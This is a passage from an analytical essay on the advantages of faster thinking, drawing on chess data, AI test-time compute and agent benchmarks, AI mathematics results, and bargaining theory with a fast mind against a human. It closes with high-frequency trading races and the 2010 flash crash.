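So the same speedup helps much more when someone is in a hurry. This is also true of amateurs. On the chess website Lichess, tournament players can choose to give up half their time. *Fair time handicaps*, an amateur analysis of tens of thousands of these games, estimates that this lowers their performance by 155 points in a 5-minute game and 293 in a 1-minute game, although some of the loss in the 1-minute game must come from the time it takes to move the pieces.

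Chess probably makes the gains from extra thinking time seem to run out faster than they usually do. Nearly every chess game is a draw once both sides play well enough, as in Hutter's example of noughts and crosses. Most real decisions have no such limit, or at least nobody is close to reaching it.

### A few more blunders

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' rapid games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds per move on average, with classical games between the same players at about 3 minutes per move. They used a program to count blunders, mostly defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one. Grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games, and 7.63 in blindfold games played at about the rapid speed.

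Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games "definite and substantial". Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that it looks small for a sixfold cut in time. The players made 36% more blunders in the rapid games, but that is fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. Gobet argued that if grandmasters mainly relied on calculating ahead, losing that much time should have hurt them more. He concluded that they mostly recognise good moves from patterns they already know.

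A small change in the quality of each move can make a big difference to the result, even if Gobet is right about how grandmasters think. Regan measured play at the same series of tournaments, the Melody Amber, and found it 200–210 rating points below standard play. A player with that advantage would have an expected score of about 76%. Gobet also points out that strong players lose more games through small errors than through blunders, and a count of blunders misses the small errors. Extra thinking time can therefore help in a contest with dozens of decisions, each building on the last, even when it barely improves any one of them.

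These are averages, and individuals vary. In the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen had a quarter of the usual time and beat Fabiano Caruana 3–0. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* rates his play there at 2945, higher than in the slow games, though with a margin of error of 190 points.

### Better players against faster ones

A large enough difference in ability can outweigh a large difference in thinking time. According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that the former world chess champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long.

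Chess programs allow a cleaner test. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the developers of Stockfish, reports games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, which is about three years older. In 10-second games, the older version needs about six times as much time to score evenly. In one-minute games, it still loses more often than it wins with eight times as much time, and the developers estimate that it would need sixteen times as much to score evenly. Three years of better programming were therefore worth a larger speedup in the longer games.

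That result is compatible with the gains that weak programs get from each doubling of thinking time, because a weak program can improve a lot and still not catch a better one. Extra time doesn't help a mind that cannot take the next step at all, like Vinge's dog, and it helps little if the mind already plays almost perfectly. It helps most when a player can find the right move but often misses it.

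*Useful data* also compares faster thinking with parallel thinking. In one-minute games, giving Stockfish eight times as much time raises its rating by 218 points, while giving it eight parallel threads raises it by 179. Eight threads are therefore about as good as one thread running five or six times faster. They fall short of an eightfold speedup even though chess parallelises well, since different threads can explore different moves.

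### AI models with longer to think

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning they do. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, scores each model separately at each thinking level. Models usually scored higher when they thought longer, but the gains shrank at the highest levels. For GPT 5.4 Pro, moving from the second-highest level to the highest added 0.012 logits, which would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 50.3%.

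A similar flattening appears when a model makes many attempts at a problem. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that results often fit a curve of the form

log P = −a × n^(−b)

where P is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, and a and b are positive constants. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.5 as an illustration, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, a hundred attempts 90% and a thousand 97%. The last 900 attempts add about six percentage points. It also reports sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. That measure has no upper limit, so the flattening there can't come from a ceiling like the one in chess.

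Longer thinking can even do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked models' answers as their reasoning grew and found that longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers made three small models keep thinking after they had finished. Dividing a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens among separate lines of thought gave about 22% higher accuracy than using it all on one line extended in this way.

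Some problems need one long line of thought. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle about which points in a network are connected, and showed that one long chain of reasoning can do as much as exponentially many short ones. A short chain stops before reaching the end of the path, and taking a vote among many short chains doesn't make any of them longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same pattern in tasks with many dependent steps. Majority voting among parallel answers helped a little, but far less than letting the model reason step by step. The paper notes that parallel answers had done much better in mathematics.

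Agents that work for hours give mixed results. The largest gain is in *AutoDataBench* (2026), where an agent writes new tasks for another model, based on existing ones. When the agent Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and its score on its worst set of tasks rose from 0.06 to 0.44. In *ReX-MLE* (2025), which tested older agents on medical imaging competitions, tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours did very little for most of them. One agent reached the 83rd percentile of human entrants on a fairly simple task, rating the quality of scans. On harder tasks, most agents stayed at the bottom because they lacked the specialist skills, which is close to Vinge's point that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insight.

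Agents also don't always use the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes one that tried six approaches to a problem and ruled them all out within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed its approach again. The researchers suspect that agents have learned from human writing how long work takes people, and so don't realise that they could reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. This is improving in some models. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a November test of engineering work, Claude Opus 5.5 worked longer whenever its instructions allowed more time, while GLM-5.3 worked the same number of hours whether it had eight or sixteen.

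*Into the Unknown* (2026) found no sign that longer runs gave better results on open research problems, and two of the slowest agents were among the worst. But nobody assigned the running times, so the comparison may not show the effect of extra time. Chess data have the same limitation. Among players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 seniors' championship, Regan rated moves that took at most 10 seconds at 3235 and moves that took 10 to 15 minutes at 1235. The slower moves rated lower because players thought longest in the positions they found hardest, and research agents may do the same.

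Extra hours also differ slightly from extra speed, because an agent can use them to run more programs as well as to think. A faster mind would shorten only the time spent generating text, which in *OWE-Bench* made up 32–73% of typical Claude runs and 93–99% of typical GPT runs.

### Open problems in mathematics

Extra thinking should help most in mathematics, where almost nothing has to wait on the physical world. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

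According to djbinder's figures, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures don't support the idea that the machines were simply checking cases very fast until they hit a counterexample.

An AI research system found one of the recent proofs, that of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the third day of a run. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about large amounts of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence produced the proof using a system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who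 posed the conjecture, wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

We can't reliably calculate a speedup from this. The conjecture dates from about 2009, and dividing seventeen years by three days gives a k of about 2,000, but nobody worked on it full time for seventeen years, and the calculation leaves out any earlier runs that failed. We also can't tell from it what kind of advantage the system had. Three days at k = 1,000 amount to about eight subjective years of thought, but a thousand copies working at human speed for three days would do the same amount of thinking. Or the system may have noticed an idea the experts had missed and needed only three days of thinking.

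djbinder's count has the same problem, since it covers many systems and doesn't hold the model, its speed or the number of copies constant. The timing does suggest that speed was not the main cause. Language models already wrote much faster than people in 2025, when famous problems were still falling at a few per year at most. Specialised hardware has made some models several times faster since then, but the models have also become much better at mathematics, and a better model can make use of a long run that would have been wasted on an older one.

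Separating these causes would take experiments like the ones with chess programs. Researchers would give one model the same problems and change only its thinking time, then change only the number of copies, then let an older model run for longer. Famous open problems are poorly suited to these experiments because once one model's proof is published, later models may have access to it.

### Which tasks reward time most

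In *GIM*, the type of task that benefits most from extra thinking depends on how much the model is already doing. Moving from low to medium thinking helped most with spatial and intuitive questions (0.42 logits). Moving from medium to high helped most with logic (0.26) and quantitative reasoning (0.22), while spatial questions and world knowledge gained only about half as much. The smaller gain in world knowledge makes sense, since someone who has never heard who won the 1934 World Cup won't work it out by thinking for another hour, though they could use that time to recheck a long sum.

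*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computing works best when it produces attempts that really differ and there is a reliable way to tell which are good. Longer reasoning is not itself what improves the answer, and without those conditions the model may just repeat its mistakes at greater length. Mathematics suits this approach very well because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Software with thorough tests is nearly as good.

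Many of the decisions that bring power over people are harder to check. A fast mind can draft ten thousand versions of a speech, but it can't find out which one will move a crowd without trying them on people or having a very good model of those people. Similarly, more thought may slightly improve a negotiator's guess at the lowest price a seller will take, but the negotiator still has to wait for the seller to respond at human speed to learn whether the guess was right.

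## How response delay changes a bargain

That wait also affects the price, because both sides lose something by waiting. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, points out that people who lost nothing by haggling would have no reason ever to compromise. In Muthoo's main example, the seller of a house would take anything above £50,000 and the buyer would pay anything up to £70,000, so they are bargaining over how to divide a surplus of £20,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably split it equally and settle on £60,000. If the buyer is desperate for a house and the seller is in no hurry, the price may be £69,000.

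Suppose the buyer is a fast mind, F, and the seller is a human, H. H needs a day to work out a counteroffer, while F, at k = 1,000, needs 86 seconds. With this difference in speed, F may get nearly all of the surplus, half of it or almost none, depending on what each side loses by refusing an offer.

### Taking turns

Economists often analyse haggling with a game that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. F proposes a way to divide the surplus. H either accepts, which ends the game, or makes a counteroffer, which F can accept or counter in turn, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each side knows how much the other loses from delay, and neither believes a threat that the other would not want to carry out. H can announce that she will refuse anything less than half, but F will ignore her if refusing would leave her worse off.

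Each side i has a discount rate, r_i, which measures how quickly a benefit loses value for that side as calendar time passes, and a response delay, D_i, which is the calendar time that side needs to make a counteroffer. By the time the counteroffer is ready, the surplus is worth a fraction d_i = exp(−r_i D_i) of what it was. At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting a day for £20,000 costs H £5.48.

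Suppose for now that saying yes takes no time. Let x be the share F gets when F makes the offer, and y the share H gets when H makes it.

1. H can take 1 − x at once, or spend D_H on a counteroffer that will get her y. F offers just enough to make her accept, so 1 − x = d_H × y.
2. F has the same choice when H makes the offer, so 1 − y = d_F × x.
3. Solving these two equations gives F's share as first proposer:

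x = (1 − d_H) ÷ (1 − d_F d_H)

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that no other split is possible between rational players. Let m be the least that F could ever get when it makes the offer. F can always refuse H's offer and get at least m after a delay of D_F, so H can never get more than 1 − d_F m from an offer of her own. She will therefore accept anything above d_H(1 − d_F m), and F can be sure of keeping the rest:

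m ≥ 1 − d_H(1 − d_F m)

Rearranging this gives m ≥ (1 − d_H) ÷ (1 − d_F d_H). The same argument applied to the most F could get gives this figure as an upper limit, so F gets exactly that. The two agree immediately because both can work out how the haggling would go.

When delays are short, d_i is close to 1 − r_i D_i, and F's share is close to

r_H D_H ÷ (r_F D_F + r_H D_H)

Binmore and colleagues assume that both sides take equally long to reply. The delays then cancel, which leaves their result, r_H ÷ (r_F + r_H). This agrees with Muthoo's principle that the more patient side gets more.

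If F and H are equally impatient in calendar time and H takes k times as long as F to reply, F's share of the surplus is k ÷ (k + 1). That is 91% at k = 10 and 99.9% at k = 1,000, where F buys the house for £50,020. Who makes the first offer hardly matters. At k = 10, even if H's delay were long enough to cost her about a tenth of the surplus, F would get 91.4% by making the first offer and 90.4% if H made it.

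F does so well because refusing an offer costs it almost nothing. When F refuses, it loses 86 seconds, which costs it about half a penny, while H loses a day each time she refuses, which costs her up to £5.48.

In Rubinstein's game, a difference of about £5 decides who gets £20,000, absurd as that seems. Muthoo (1999) writes in *The Rubinstein Model* that bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two sides' haggling costs, not their absolute size. The game leaves out annoyance, which might well lead a real seller to refuse £50,020.

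Rubinstein's game also stops giving a definite answer when delay costs both sides little enough. Binmore and colleagues consider two equally patient people dividing a dollar in whole cents. If a round of delay costs less than a cent, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this seldom matters, because people don't usually measure their own impatience more finely than they measure money. But if the buyer and the seller both ran at k = 1,000, a round would cost each of them half a penny, and they might notice even that small a loss, in which case the game would not predict a price for the house.

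### Impatience in subjective time

F might instead be as impatient as H per subjective hour, for instance because it ages at that rate. F would then lose as much by waiting one calendar day as H loses by waiting a thousand, so r_F = k × r_H. F's delay is k times shorter, but F loses k times as much per minute of delay, so r_F D_F equals r_H D_H. The two split the surplus evenly and the house sells for £60,000, however fast F is.

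### When saying yes takes time

The calculation so far also assumes that H can accept an offer instantly. But she may need a day to understand the contract before she can safely sign it or make a counteroffer.

Suppose that accepting takes each side exactly as long as making a counteroffer. H then loses her day whatever she decides, so it gives her no reason to accept. If she makes a counteroffer instead of signing, the only extra delay is the 86 seconds F takes to reply. If F refuses H's offer, it has to wait another day for her answer. Refusal now costs each side the other's delay, and the equations become

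1 − x = exp(−r_H D_F) × y and 1 − y = exp(−r_F D_H) × x

For short delays, F's share is close to r_H D_F ÷ (r_H D_F + r_F D_H). If F and H are equally impatient in calendar time, this is 1 ÷ (k + 1), the tiny share that H got before. If F is instead as impatient as H per subjective hour, its share falls to 1 ÷ (k² + 1).

| Time to accept | Equal impatience per | F's share at k = 10 | F's share at k = 1,000 | House price at k = 1,000 |
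|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | calendar hour | 91% | 99.9% | £50,020 |
| None | subjective hour | 50% | 50% | £60,000 |
| Same as a counteroffer | calendar hour | 9% | 0.1% | £69,980 |
| Same as a counteroffer | subjective hour | 1% | 0.0001% | £69,999.98 |

Most real negotiations fall between these extremes. If accepting takes each side a fraction a of the time it needs for a counteroffer, H's extra wait when she refuses is (1 − a)D_H + aD_F, and F's is (1 − a)D_F + aD_H. With equal impatience in calendar time, F's share is then

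((1 − a)k + a) ÷ (k + 1)

For a very fast F, this is close to 1 − a. So once F is fast enough, making it faster hardly changes the price, which then depends mainly on how much longer a person takes to make a counteroffer than to accept. If accepting takes half as long as making a counteroffer, the split is even at any k.

James Costain's model in *Costly Decisions and Sequential Bargaining* (2017) offers one rough way to estimate a. In the model, the time a decision takes is proportional to how far it moves someone from choosing at random. A perfect choice between yes and no therefore takes time in proportion to ln 2, or 0.69, and a perfect choice among 20,000 prices, one for each whole pound, takes time in proportion to ln 20,000, or 9.9. Dividing the first by the second gives a = 0.07, which leaves F with about 93% of the surplus.

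This probably makes accepting look too easy. H can't tell whether £55,000 is a good offer until she has some idea of what a counteroffer would get her, and by then she has done most of the work of making one. For a long contract, *a* might well be close to 1, since her lawyers have to read all of it before she signs but might need to redraft only two clauses.

### Who waits for whom

The result that slow acceptance favours H also depends on F waiting for its turn. Perry and Reny (1993), in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers*, let both sides make offers whenever they like, except that each must pause for a fixed time after its own offer. If both can react almost instantly, every equilibrium resembles Rubinstein's. If reacting takes time, they may agree late, and the possible delay grows without limit as reactions get slower. According to Costain, the shares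 in Perry and Reny's game can also differ from one equilibrium to another. Rubinstein's formula is therefore a good guide when both sides react quickly. But F's tiny share of 1 ÷ (k + 1) depends on strict turn-taking, so it is not a safe prediction for people who can interrupt each other.

F could also try answering slowly on purpose. If accepting takes as long as countering, H loses little time by refusing because F replies quickly. If F answered only once a week, H would lose a week by refusing, while F would still lose only a day, and F's share would rise to 7/8. But F would have to be unable to break its own rule, because once H has refused, F would rather answer at once. Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that negotiators can often bind themselves like this. It might be easier for software than for a person, if the software's owner agreed to switch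 it on for only an hour a week.

Slow institutions already have a similar advantage. If a parliament needs six months to approve any version of a treaty, the other side knows that asking for one more change will delay the treaty by another six months. Muthoo describes governments that make public promises before trade talks to make it harder for themselves to back down. A legislature that nobody can hurry may have much the same effect without a public promise.

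A deadline can reverse the advantage again. If H can say yes in a moment but needs a day to make a counteroffer, and the sale has to close by five o'clock, an offer that reaches her at noon is effectively final. Binmore and colleagues leave out games in which only one side makes offers, because those games give that side all the bargaining power. F can create the same situation by holding its offer until the last afternoon. H's best protection is to send F an offer of her own the day before.

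### What a breakdown costs

Bargainers may settle quickly because they are impatient or because something outside the negotiation might end it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes these two reasons. In one of Muthoo's examples of the second, a corrupt policeman and a criminal are still haggling over a bribe when an honest policeman turns up.

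The honest policeman arrives in calendar time, however fast anyone thinks. Suppose there is a breakdown risk λ per unit of calendar time, and a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing. The risk works like extra impatience, so each side's discount rate rises by λ. If accepting is instant and F is as impatient as H per subjective hour, with H's own rate equal to r, F's share becomes

k(r + λ) ÷ (2kr + (k + 1)λ)

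Without breakdown risk, F's share of the surplus is one half, as before. As λ grows, the share approaches k ÷ (k + 1), because H's day of thinking exposes the deal to a day's risk of breakdown and F's 86 seconds expose it to almost none. At k = 1,000 and r = 10% a year, even a small risk gives F most of the surplus. F gets 97% if the chance of breakdown is 1% a day, and 82% if it is 0.1% a day.

In the standard game, where both sides take equally long to reply, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein find that a dominant breakdown risk makes bargaining power more equal. Here it makes power less equal because the delays are unequal. If accepting takes as long as making a counteroffer, however, breakdown risk doesn't give F an advantage, because F's refusal exposes the deal to another of H's long delays. F's share then never rises above 1 ÷ (k + 1).

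Breakdowns rarely leave people with nothing, however. In Muthoo's version of the house sale, house prices may suddenly rise. The seller would then sell to somebody else for a profit of £3,000, and the buyer would find another house that left them £7,000 better off. Only the remaining £10,000 is in dispute, so the price must be between £53,000 and £63,000. If the risk of breakdown outweighs impatience and accepting is instant, F at k = 1,000 pays £53,010. F takes nearly all of the disputed £10,000, but H gets £2,990 more than she would at £50,020.

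### Paying by the hour

Some costs of waiting, such as daily legal fees and hotel bills, don't depend on the size of the deal. Rubinstein also solved this version of the game and got a much more extreme result. If each side pays a fixed amount per round, the side that pays less gets everything or almost everything, even if the difference is tiny.

For F and H, this makes speed either decisive or useless, depending on how long it takes to accept an offer. If both lose the same amount per calendar hour of delay and accepting is instant, F takes the whole surplus even when it is only 1% faster. If accepting takes as long as countering, H takes nearly all of it.

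If the cost of hardware is proportional to speed, F pays k times as much per hour as H but takes 1/k of the time to reply. If F's cost per reply exactly equals H's, many different splits are possible, and in some of them the two waste time before agreeing. But if F can pause while H is reading, and pausing costs less than 1/k of what H pays per hour, F gets the whole surplus even when accepting an offer is slow.

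People can also change how much waiting hurts them. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher got the Coal Board to build up a year's stock of coal before the government took on the miners' union. The strike that followed lasted almost exactly a year, and the miners went back to work without a deal. The government won because it could wait longer, not because its negotiators thought faster. Similarly, a human seller with savings and somewhere to live can wait longer than one who has to move out on Friday.

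### Other offers

H's best protection may be another buyer. Binmore and colleagues show that a person's outside option affects the price only if it is better than what the bargain would give them anyway. The bargain then has to match it. Suppose someone else offers H £58,000. However quickly F replies, it now has to pay £58,000 for the house instead of £50,020, and H's share of the surplus rises from £20 to £8,000.

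Outside options matter most to whoever would otherwise do badly, so they can also help F. When accepting is slow, F faces a price of £69,980. But while H reads the contract, F can study every other listing in the country and write to hundreds of sellers. If one of them will sell an equally good house for £58,000, H has to match that price or lose the sale. The other sellers still reply at human speed, but F can wait for all of them at once. H could write to other buyers too, but she would write fewer letters in a day.

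The effect of outside options depends on when people can leave. In face-to-face haggling, someone who wants to walk out usually hears one more offer first, and the results above assume this. Binmore and colleagues also discuss markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone, and someone can make an offer and threaten to hang up if the other side refuses. Shaked found that such a game has several equilibria, and the other side believes the threat in only some of them. A fast buyer who is already talking to fifty sellers would be more likely to make the threat believable.

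### Better guesses and visible hesitation

Rubinstein's players never make mistakes, so thinking longer only delays them. In Costain's model, people who take longer also decide more accurately. Suppose H starts with even odds on a yes-or-no decision and has just enough time to get it right 60% of the time. By Costain's measure, a perfect decision would take about 34 times as long. If F needs only 1/k of H's time to reach the same accuracy, then F can decide perfectly in the time H has whenever k is above about 34. Costain's simulated bargains closely resemble Rubinstein's, except that agreement takes some time and people sometimes reject offers.

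This probably overstates what F gains by thinking. Costain assumes a decision-maker already has enough information to value every option and only needs time to work through it, but F doesn't know the lowest price H will take.

H may reveal her lowest price by hesitating. People decide quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested whether bargainers use this. A seller named a price and, if the buyer refused, could name one more. Only the buyer knew what the item was worth to them. To represent the effect of delay, any profit from a sale at the second price was cut by a fifth. If the item could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, a seller who ignored timing should ask 45 and then 37.5.

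In Konovalov and Krajbich's bargaining experiments, buyers took longer to refuse good offers than bad ones. On average, a buyer who valued the item at 60 took longer to refuse a price of 40 than one who valued it at 50. Sellers who could see the response times made smaller price cuts after slow refusals. In the paper's illustration, a seller might come down to 20 for the quick buyer but only to 30 for the slow one. Buyers who knew that the seller could see their response times refused faster, but their timing still revealed how good the offer had been.

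People don't always notice these clues. Konovalov and Krajbich found little sign that participants used timing when they could see it from the start but nothing drew their attention to it. In a separate survey, nearly half of respondents said they paid attention to timing when they bargained. F would easily notice these clues, because it could time every reply to the millisecond and compare it with H's earlier ones. H could learn much less from F's timing. At k = 1,000, a hesitation that lasts two seconds for F takes two milliseconds by the clock, and an ordinary internet connection would hide it.

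H can protect herself by replying to every offer exactly a day after it arrives, whatever she thinks of it. This works better than trying to answer quickly, because people who rush make more mistakes. But it also delays deals she wants and would otherwise have accepted quickly.

Speed helps F less when F knows something about its own position that H doesn't. In Admati and Perry (1987), bargainers who don't know each other's strength deliberately delay to show that they can tolerate waiting. The delay persists even when they could exchange offers almost instantly, because a buyer who is happy to wait a month can prove it only by waiting, and F's speed doesn't make a calendar month pass any sooner.

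### Bargaining in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether patience brings bargaining power, though only with people on both sides. An early experiment by Paola Manzini, published in 2001, found no effect. Manzini first measured how much participants discounted delayed money, then had them bargain over two rounds. Pairs who agreed in the first round received the money the next day, and those who agreed in the second received it a month later. The person making the first offer knew the other's measured discount factor but almost entirely ignored it.

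In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) created differences in patience instead of measuring them. The two people in each pair took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal delayed the payment by a week for one person and a month for the other. Kim and colleagues assigned these delays at random and told both people what they were. After each refusal, there was also a 25% chance that the bargaining would end.

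The people with weekly delays did better, as the theory predicts, but the average effects were below 3.5% of the money. About half of all first offers were equal splits, whichever side made them, and people accepted close to three-quarters of first offers.

These rules lead to the same equations as the game with instant acceptance, with the weekly bargainer as F and a k of about 4.3. At a discount rate of 10% a year, and with no risk of the game ending, the weekly bargainer should get 81%. But the 25% risk of the game ending applied to each round, not each day, so it affected both sides equally and far outweighed the difference in delay. With that risk included, the formula gives the first proposer 58% if they are the weekly bargainer and 57% if they are the monthly one. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence against the theory, which predicts a large effect here only if people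 discount money very steeply. The many equal splits are stronger evidence against it, because a self-interested first proposer should have asked for more than half.

Two variations suggest that people care mostly about whether they can have money now. When Kim and colleagues delayed everybody's payment by an extra week, the advantage of the weekly bargainers was no longer statistically significant. When each refusal delayed both sides' payment by a week but only one person had the extra week's delay, that person had the advantage, apparently because immediate payment tempted the other. This may limit what F can gain from fast replies in a house sale, where the money usually arrives weeks after the agreement. It also suggests a tactic for F, which could offer to pay the same day.

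Fairness would probably protect H from the most extreme prices. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave the two players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Its model had to include a tendency to refuse unfair offers in order to explain how far opening offers moved from one game to the next. If H would refuse £20 out of a £20,000 surplus on principle, F has to offer her more.

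But players in the same experiment also adjusted their opening offers, usually moving them away from the previous game's agreement in the direction a short-sighted profit-seeker would choose. If F dealt with thousands of sellers a week, it could lower its offers a little at a time and see which ones people still accepted.

These experiments do not show how people would bargain when the other side thinks much faster, or whether accepting slowly would help them. An experimenter could test this by having people haggle with an AI system over real money. Half could accept an offer by pressing a button, and the other half would have to spend ten minutes reading a contract before giving any answer. If the formula is right, the people who had to read the contract would get the better price.

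## When acting first wins: markets, cyberattacks and weapons

Speed is more directly useful for acts that need nobody's consent, such as taking the last parking space, than for negotiation, where the other side still has to agree. When no consent is needed, the fast party may have finished before anyone else has started.

Acting first works when the fast party can finish before others detect the act and respond, and when nobody can undo it or impose a penalty larger than the gain. On a Thursday night in February 2016, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, thieves sent 35 orders for payments from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, worth nearly $1 billion in total. The New York weekend followed, and then a public holiday in the Philippines, where $81 million had gone. The thieves did not need to think quickly, because they had picked four days when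 the banks would be slow to respond. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, but much of the $81 million disappeared through casinos, and the Bangladesh central bank has recovered only a small part of it.

### Why a slow response can still deter

A speed camera can't stop a car, and the fine arrives by post a week or two later, but drivers brake for it anyway. Suppose a theft brings a gain G, and the thief expects a penalty L with probability q after a time T. If the thief has a discount rate r, the theft pays only when

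G > q × L × exp(−r × T)

Suppose a theft would gain £1 million, the penalty is £3 million, and the thief discounts future losses at 10% a year. If the penalty is 90% certain but comes two years later, the expected loss is worth about £2.2 million today, so the theft isn't worth it. If the penalty is immediate but only 30% likely, the expected loss is £0.9 million, so the theft pays.

This assumes that the thief is patient in calendar time. A mind at k = 1,000 that discounts at 10% per subjective year would hardly care about anything two calendar years away. Even if the penalty were 90% certain, it would have to arrive within about three and a half days to deter the thief, and no court works that fast. An emulated manager at k = 8,000, who lasts about two weeks before declining, would be gone before the trial. The law would have to punish the manager's firm instead, which would give the firm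 a reason to watch its managers closely.

### Races on the stock exchange

The best measurements of the value of acting first come from financial markets, where computers record the time of every order. Trading firms post standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If the price of American share-index futures jumps in Chicago, related offers elsewhere become out of date. Other firms rush to accept them, and the firms that posted them rush to cancel.

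Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the way exchanges handle messages one at a time in order of arrival. Somebody wins even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment. If N equally fast firms race and one of them posted the offer that the news made outdated, that firm cancels in time with probability 1/N. With six firms, a rival takes the offer five times out of six. Firms that post offers charge everyone a little more to cover these losses.

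Budish and colleagues followed one such trade, between an index future and a fund that tracks the same index, from 2005 to 2011. As competition made firms faster, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, but the profit on each one stayed about the same.

For years nobody knew how common these races were, because ordinary market data leave out the firms that lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured them using the London Stock Exchange's own records, which include the messages it sent to notify firms that they were too late. The records covered about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

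The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If orders had arrived at random, there would have been one or two near-collisions a day. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10 microseconds. All the races in a share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

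A typical race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year (range $2.3–8.4 billion) in the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the firm that lost was usually one of the same six. Slower firms had posted more than half of the offers taken in the races.

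An emulated trader would do badly in these races, which simple programs win because there is hardly anything to decide. At a speedup of k = 1,000, the emulation would take about 250 microseconds to react, while the fastest firms in London could respond to an update in 29 microseconds. It would need a speedup of more than 8,000 just to match them, and even then it would have no time to think.

The winners' power over everyone else is also limited. The races cost about £42 for every £1 million traded, which large investors notice but ordinary savers don't. No firm has used a lead of a few microseconds to take over the stock market, largely because five others have paid to be nearly as fast.

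### Taking away the prize for speed

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold batch auctions, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then processing them all together at a single price. This would make a small lead almost useless. If one firm is 79 microseconds faster than another, the lead matters only when news breaks in the last 79 microseconds before an auction closes. With auctions a tenth of a second apart, that is less than one time in a thousand. Otherwise, both firms get their orders in and have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

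An exchange can also delay orders deliberately, which traders call a speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Delaying everybody equally doesn't change who wins a race, so IEX lets its own computers update certain customers' prices without the delay. Other exchanges delay only the orders that take an offer, which gives whoever posted the offer time to cancel it.

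Trials of speed bumps have given mixed results. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began imposing a delay of one to three milliseconds on most orders that took a posted offer. The economists Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf found that firms posting offers on Alpha lost less to faster rivals, but costs rose on other Canadian exchanges. Researchers publishing through the Bank of Canada found no effect on trading costs across the whole market. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later after failing to win much business.

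None of these trials tested a delay that applied to every exchange. On Alpha, a firm could watch the other exchanges and use the extra milliseconds to withdraw its orders, so the delay partly moved the advantage from one group of fast firms to another. A whole market can run on batch auctions, as Taiwan's stock exchange did for years, at intervals of seconds, before it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

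Neither remedy does much for a human trader. Someone who takes ten seconds to read a headline misses a hundred auctions if they come every tenth of a second. The auctions would have to be about 17 minutes apart for that person to be too late only 1% of the time, which would frustrate anyone who wanted to sell immediately. Someone who needs a day to decide would need them 100 days apart for the same result. Using a fast program is much easier, and most investors in effect already do.

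### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

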